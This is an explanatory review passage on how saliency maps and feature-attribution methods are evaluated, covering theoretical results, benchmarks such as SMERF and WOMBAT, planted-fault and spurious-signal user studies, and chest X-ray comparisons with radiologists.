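Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, study what the axioms imply for one fixed model. They assume that a method is complete and linear, and that it gives zero to features the model ignores. They prove that for a smooth model f, its scores at x with baseline x′ must equal

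∇f(x) × (x − x′), feature by feature, plus a remainder

The first part is gradient × input, measured from the baseline. If small changes to the model cause only proportionately small changes in the scores, and all features lie between 0 and 1, the remainder is at most LdM/2 in size, where d is the number of features, M is the model's largest curvature, and L measures how strongly the scores respond to changes in the model. A linear model has no curvature, so all methods that satisfy the axioms give it the same scores.

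Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that such methods may therefore share the known faults of gradient × input, such as its resemblance to an edge detector. But the bound gives little support for this in ReLU networks. They extend the theorem to these networks by smoothing each kink over a width w and then shrinking w. The third function's slope changes by 4 at its kink, so the smoothed kink has a curvature of at least 4/w, which grows without limit as w shrinks. At x = 1, gradient × input is −2 and the Integrated Gradients score is 1, so the two can differ considerably. With thousands of pixels, the factor d makes the bound even looser.

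They consider completeness and the rule about ignored features too restrictive, and keep only linearity. In their alternative, the user first decides how to score the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it. Sums of these models can approximate continuous models, so linearity then determines the scores for continuous models too. Each score is a weighted average of the model's outputs over the input space, with user-chosen weights that may be negative.

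This does not by itself solve the problem of identical scores. In their two-feature example, they score x₁ by averaging the output over all values of x₂. With a single feature there is nothing to average over, so the score is the output, which is 1 for all three functions in the table. Other weights would separate the functions, because the weights determine what the score measures. For example, subtracting the output at 0.99 from the output at 1.01 and dividing by 0.02 gives 1, 0 and −2, which is direct querying written as an attribution method.

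### Correlated features and equally good models

Caraker and colleagues proved a different kind of impossibility in May 2026. They consider rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP scores across many inputs, and compare many models trained on the same data. They want a ranking to have three properties:

- **Faithful:** it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's scores do.
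- **Stable:** it is the same for every model in the set.
- **Complete:** it puts one of every two features above the other. This has nothing to do with scores summing to the output.

The proof starts from the assumption that when two features are correlated, some model in the set gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues checked this four-line argument in the proof-checking program Lean. For neural networks, the result depends on whether training makes one of the correlated features dominate and whether a different random start can make the other dominate.

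Their survey suggests that the assumption often holds, since retraining made the feature rankings unstable in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied.

This theorem is about many equally good models that no single ranking fits, unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which is about one map that fits many functions. It doesn't count against a map of one model's prediction. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical in all the data, and one model outputs x₁ while another outputs x₂. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, their Integrated Gradients scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are correct. The average, (½, ½), reflects the fact that the data give no reason to prefer either feature, but it describes neither model. A lender who has to explain a decision made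 by the first model needs (1, 0), even if retraining would have produced the second.

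## Whether maps reveal faults and evidence that are already known

When a map highlights something unexpected, either the network relied on it or the method wrongly marked it as important. Researchers can tell which only if they already know what the network relies on. A test with a known answer is therefore stronger than a randomisation test, which even random noise can pass if its seed is derived from the network's weights.

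Tests with a known answer are less realistic because nobody fully knows what a large network trained on ordinary photographs relies on. Researchers instead use invented images, photographs with a planted signal, or small networks built by hand. Examples include BlockMNIST and Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs. A failure on such a test proves that a method can go wrong, but researchers can infer little from the failure rate about how often the method fails on X-rays.

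### Fixing the rule through the training data

In BlockMNIST, one object determines the answer. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) tests how well maps do when a prediction depends on several objects together. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 × 64 pixels that can contain a letter, a large box and a small box, in random positions. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 12 groups of images.

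The researchers chose a rule and used it to label each group. Under one rule, the label is 1 if both boxes are present and 0 otherwise, so three groups get 1 and nine get 0. They trained a small convolutional network and tested it on new images from every group. Some groups differ by a single object, so comparing their predictions shows whether that object affects the network's prediction. The networks were right at least 90 per cent of the time in every group, and always right for the two simplest rules.

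Kim and colleagues tested ten leading methods on seven rules. Two rules were simple, with one object determining the answer, and five were complex. Their main score was the share of a map's attribution that fell on the relevant objects, and they counted a score above 0.5 as a success.

| Methods | Average score, simple rules | Average score, complex rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet, guided backpropagation | Low | Low |
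| Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT | Above 0.5 | Barely 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP | Above 0.5 | Much lower than for simple rules |

A gradient map could do far better than chance and still fall short of the 0.5 threshold. The large box covers 100 of the 4,096 pixels, so a map with the same value at every pixel would put only 2.4 per cent of its attribution there. On a second measure, the overlap between the brightest pixels and the relevant objects, no method averaged above 0.5 for complex rules.

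Results also differed widely between groups, which the averages don't show. Even for simple rules, irrelevant objects took attribution away from the relevant one whenever they were in the image. One version of DeepLIFT was the only method that succeeded in every group for both simple rules. For complex rules, only the ε-rule of LRP succeeded in every group, and only when the answer depended on both boxes being present.

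Kim and colleagues also compared Integrated Gradients maps of the same images for networks that had learned different rules. The maps highlighted almost every object, whatever the rule. In one image, the large box looked like the most important object even for a network that used only the letter. Someone who didn't already know the rule could not have worked it out from these maps.

The drop from simple to complex rules also appeared with AlexNet and VGG16. Adversarial training improved the gradient and SmoothGrad for simple rules, as it did on BlockMNIST, but every method still did worse for complex ones. With photographs of baseball stadiums in place of the black background, every method scored far below 0.5 on its worst group, even for simple rules.

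### What counts as the right answer

SMERF's answer key depends on what the map is supposed to show. Under one complex rule, if the large box is absent, the answer is 0 for the letter A and 1 for the letter B. If the large box is present, the answer is 1 with the small box and 0 without it. An image with the large box, no small box and the letter B therefore has the answer 0. Removing the letter leaves the answer at 0, while removing the large box changes it to 1. By SMERF's standard, a map of this image should therefore highlight only the large box.

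The Shapley value gives a different answer because it also considers what the letter would do without the box. Let b be the network's output for a blank image. The output is 1 for the letter alone, 0 for the box alone and 0 for both, so the scores are

letter: (1 − b)/2, box: −(1 + b)/2

If b is 0, the two scores are equal in size, and a perfectly calculated Shapley map would put half its attribution on an object classed as irrelevant in SMERF. If b is ½, the letter gets a quarter of the attribution. The training data for this rule contained no blank images, so b could be anything.

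This matters because 13 of the 15 versions of the methods had their lowest score for this rule on this kind of image. Part of that failure may come from a difference in the question being asked, but that can't explain all of it, because most methods gave the letter more attribution than the box, which the Shapley value would never do for an output between 0 and 1.

### Building the network by hand

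Checking a trained network's answers shows which rule it follows, but not how it computes the rule. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) removed that uncertainty in *WOMBAT* by setting the weights of 14 graph neural networks themselves. These networks treat a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds and pass information from each atom to its neighbours. Each network detects one chemical motif, a particular arrangement of atoms. The researchers tested each network on molecules with its motif and on more than five million real molecules without it, and found no errors.

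The correct map highlights only the atoms of the motif. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a map ranks a random motif atom above a random atom outside the motif. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that gives every atom the same value scores 0.5.

Each network came in two versions that made the same predictions but differed in the last step. The first takes the maximum, over all atoms, of a number Pᵢ that is positive only where the network has found the motif. The second calculates

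output = 1 − Π ReLU(1 − Pᵢ)

which is 1 if the motif occurs anywhere and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Average AUROC, maximum | Average AUROC, capped output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value, estimated by sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

The gradient methods fail on the capped version because of saturation. In a real molecule with the motif, Pᵢ is at least 1, so the factor ReLU(1 − Pᵢ) is zero and the software also takes its slope to be zero, which gives every atom a score of zero. With the maximum, the gradient reaches only one copy of the motif, so the map for a molecule with two copies leaves one out.

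### An error that Integrated Gradients makes on individual molecules

Integrated Gradients had a near-perfect average score of 0.999, but for one motif, its map ranked an atom outside the motif too high in about 15 per cent of molecules. Matuszek and colleagues traced errors of this kind to the path from the baseline to the input. In one molecule, a carbon atom outside the motif scored higher than some of the motif's own atoms. Fading this carbon in or out did not change the prediction when the rest of the molecule was intact. But Integrated Gradients fades in all the atoms together, and halfway along the path the carbon briefly helped raise the output.

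A function of two inputs shows how this happens. Let

f(a, b) = the smaller of 1 and a(1 + b)

where a is 1 if the motif is present and b is 1 if some other atom is present. For these real inputs, f always equals a, so b is irrelevant. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal t, and the output t(1 + t) reaches 1 at t ≈ 0.618. Until then, the slope in b is t, so Integrated Gradients gives b a score of 0.618²/2 ≈ 0.19 and gives a the remaining 0.81. The Shapley value gives b zero, because it only compares inputs in which each atom is either fully present or absent.

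Integrated Gradients has correctly calculated the quantity it defines, because the network does respond to b when a is about one half. But a molecule can't contain half an atom, so a user who wants to know which atoms determined the prediction gets an answer that includes the network's behaviour on impossible molecules.

The researchers then built a network that makes this error much more common. The original network detects a carbon atom that has one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen, and Integrated Gradients explains its predictions perfectly. The new version adds four layers that check that each atom has a neighbour, then only copy what the network has already found. Every atom in these molecules has a neighbour, so the predictions stay the same. The average AUROC fell only to 0.97, but 7.6 per cent of molecules still had a perfect map. This is a strict standard, since one misplaced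 atom makes a map imperfect, but someone reading a single map may well care about that atom.

Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to rank methods and don't claim that these errors are common in trained networks. Also, none of the 14 motifs contains a ring, although many molecules do. But the benchmark lets researchers explain each error, which they can rarely do with a trained network.

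### Planting faults in a classifier

Many people use saliency maps to look for faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, created four kinds of fault and checked whether the maps exposed them:

| Fault | How the researchers created it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
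| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images | Maps of a mislabelled image looked much the same as with the right label |
| Damaged weights | Replaced learned weights with random ones, from the output layer down | Guided backpropagation and similar methods barely reacted to the upper layers |
| Unfamiliar images | Showed pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits or photographs | Maps often looked like those from a network trained on clothing |

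The misleading background is the most encouraging case. The network classified pictures of empty sky and empty bamboo forest with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had clearly learned the background. For 13 of the 15 methods, the maps had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70 with a mask that covered only the background. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. They scored 0.89 and 0.98 when the researchers weighted the mask by each method's own map of the background without the animal, but this is a weaker test because it partly compares a method with itself.

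The clothing experiment is another reason not to judge maps by eye. Gradient maps from a network trained on clothing and from one trained on digits had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70, but the rank correlation between their pixels was 0.001.

### What people relied on

The 2020 study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw dog photographs, the model's predictions and one kind of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The table gives median ratings.

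| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels in training | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the models trained on wrong labels, mostly because they could see the predictions were wrong. They rejected a model with a randomised top layer for the same reason, and rarely mentioned the maps. Adebayo and colleagues note that most people can recognise a dog breed, and that users might behave differently on a task they know nothing about.

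The model with the misleading background got a wide range of ratings, and some participants still recommended it. But most participants said its map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, its median rating was two points lower than the normal model's. The maps therefore probably helped some people notice the fault, but the study had no group that saw predictions without maps, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the maps.

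### Signals that the user does not suspect

A tester who already suspects that a model relies on the background knows where to look on a map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help users who have no such suspicion. They planted three spurious signals, which predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with it: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They treated the tag and stripes as visible and the blur as invisible.

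The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or named dog breeds. In the bone-age data, for example, every X-ray from the pre-puberty class carried the tag "MGH". To test whether a network relied on a signal, the researchers added the signal to images the network had put in other classes. They classed the network as spurious if more than 85 per cent of these images moved to the target class, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did so for every signal and class.

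They then compared maps of tagged images with a mask that covered only the tag. The table gives the SSIM with this mask.

| Method | Bone age, spurious network | Bone age, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

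The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also when the network didn't. For dog breeds, the gradient map of a normal network matched the tag slightly better than the map of a network that relied on it. Dark areas shared by the map and the mask raise all these scores, so the gap between the two networks is more informative than either score alone. That gap is clear for Integrated Gradients on bone age but close to zero on dog breeds, so a bright tag is not good evidence that the network relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

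To imitate a user who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on images without it. High similarity would mean that nothing in the spurious network's map could raise suspicion. Guided backpropagation scored between 0.64 and 0.75, but the other three methods scored 0.32 to 0.42, which mostly counts as weak similarity on the paper's own scale. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown tag. These scores don't establish that conclusion, but it may still be right, because two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much, and a user would not have a normal network to compare with.

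The measure also assumes that the user never looks at an image that contains the signal. If every X-ray in one class carries a tag, someone who browses maps for that class will see the tag highlighted.

### A test with 200 participants

The 2022 paper's user study is better evidence because it included a group that saw no explanations. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other uninformed. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, influence-function results, or only the predictions of a dog-breed model. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as a tag, affects a class, and influence functions find the training images that most affected a prediction. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model.

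| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, spurious model | Informed, normal model | Informed, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

None of the explanations led uninformed participants to clearly reject the spurious model. Among informed participants, only those shown TCAV scores rejected it. TCAV had an advantage because it produces a score for the suspected signal by name, while a person looking at a heat map has to judge how much brightness indicates a problem.

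SmoothGrad still helped somewhat. Participants who saw its maps rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, whether or not they had been warned, while uninformed participants who saw only predictions rated the two models equally. The paper marks the SmoothGrad result for uninformed participants as statistically significant. The spurious model's median rating with SmoothGrad was 3, the middle of the scale, so the maps made people less confident in a faulty model but did not persuade them to reject it.

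Other studies cited in the two papers also found limited benefits. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output on new images. In a large study by Nguyen and colleagues, maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

To confirm that a network relies on a visible signal, the 2022 paper recommends computing maps for images that contain the signal and for the class that the signal predicts. But a user who already suspects a tag can also paste it onto other images and count how many predictions change, which is how the researchers established that their networks relied on spurious signals. This tests the suspicion directly, and it also works for an invisible signal like blur. A map is more useful for finding something to test, as it was with the snow behind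 the wolves.

### Chest X-rays

Medical images provide another kind of known answer, because radiologists can outline where a disease is. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and one for pneumonia. They measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a map ranks every diseased pixel above every healthy one. For comparison, they trained networks specifically to locate the disease.

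| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency methods, worst to best | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.160 to 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Methods that failed weight randomisation | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Every method failed at least one of the study's tests. The number of methods that failed weight randomisation varied between image collections, so a method's result on one collection may not hold for another.

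The study measured repeatability by comparing maps from two networks of the same design, trained separately. Most methods were less repeatable than the networks trained to locate disease. This is a problem for a doctor who wants a stable answer, but it doesn't show that either map is wrong, because two networks can rely on different parts of an X-ray. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* (2025) similarly reports that accuracy and the overlap between maps and experts' outlines both varied substantially between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

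Arun and colleagues recommend using a detection or segmentation network to locate disease. This is sensible, but comparing saliency maps with these networks is weaker evidence of whether the maps are faithful to the classifier. The networks learned from experts' markings, whereas a classifier learns only whether the disease is present and need not use all of the diseased area.

### Comparing maps with radiologists

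Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, added a comparison with human experts. Two radiologists outlined ten conditions in chest X-rays to provide the reference answer, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them in the same X-rays to show how closely experts agree. The researchers tested seven saliency methods on three network designs, averaging across 30 trained networks for each combination. They included only X-rays on which the network had correctly found the condition, so that wrong predictions would not count against the maps.

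Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6 per cent worse than that of the second group of radiologists. When the comparison used only the single most representative point from each map and each radiologist, Grad-CAM's rate of hitting the outlined area was 29.4 per cent worse. The gap was widest for lung lesions. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference outlines significantly better than the radiologists.

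Grad-CAM did especially badly when the abnormality was small, had a complex shape or appeared in several places. This is probably due in part to its coarse grid, which can hardly show the shape of a thin tube. The network classified support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well (AUROC 0.969), but only 35.7 per cent of the maps' brightest points were on the device.

The maps also tended to be better when the network was more confident. This is useful because the network's confidence is available for every new patient, unlike a radiologist's outline. However, high confidence doesn't guarantee a good map.

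### When the outline and the map disagree

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether poor localisation comes from the network or from the saliency method. Suppose a network recognises a collapsed lung mainly by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. It will often give the right answer, and a faithful map will highlight the drain. The radiologist's outline covers the collapsed area, so the faithful map gets a bad score. A method that highlighted unusual-looking parts of the lung would get a better score, even though its map wouldn't show what the network mainly relied on.

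| What the network relies on | What the map highlights | Agrees with the outline? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed area | Collapsed area | Yes | Yes |
| Collapsed area | Drain | No | No |
| Drain | Drain | No | Yes |
| Drain | Collapsed area | Yes | No |

Agreement with the expert's outline therefore doesn't show whether the map is faithful. Limiting the comparison to correct predictions doesn't solve this, because the network in the example is correct for the wrong reason. In the breast MRI study, where the network was right on only 57 per cent of scans, an expert's outline would have been an even less reliable guide to what the network used.

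A network can also rely on the disease itself without using the whole area a radiologist outlines. To judge whether a heart is enlarged, it might need only the heart's left and right edges. A faithful map would then mark two thin strips, while the radiologist outlines the entire heart.

When a map highlights the chest drain in an X-ray of a collapsed lung, editing the image can test whether the network relies on the drain or the map is wrong. If covering the drain lowers the predicted probability of a collapsed lung and covering other areas of the same size doesn't, the network probably relies on the drain, and the map has revealed a fault in the network. If covering the drain makes no difference but covering the collapsed area does, the map is more likely to be wrong.

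### Maps that stay the same when the prediction changes

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested whether maps change when predictions do, without using outlines. They altered chest X-rays slightly and found that, for popular methods, changes in the maps were only weakly related to changes in the predictions. They lowered a commercial prototype's AUROC by 8.6 per cent without affecting its saliency maps. Experts who tried to identify the altered X-rays were right less than 44.8 per cent of the time. A doctor could therefore see an X-ray that looks unaltered, with an unchanged map, and have no sign that the prediction had become less reliable.

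Some clinical researchers now combine several of these checks. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, published in October 2026, evaluated the maps of a network that outlines lesions in MRI scans. For all 47 test patients, the study compared the share of attribution inside the lesion with the share of the image the lesion covers, which is the share expected from an uninformative map. It also used deletion and insertion tests and weight randomisation.

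The network's outlines tended to be more accurate when its maps were more concentrated on the lesion, with a rank correlation of 0.405. A spread-out map might therefore be a sign that the network's outline is poor. But the correlation is too weak to establish this for one patient, and calculating the share of the map inside the lesion requires an expert's outline, which a new patient would not yet have.
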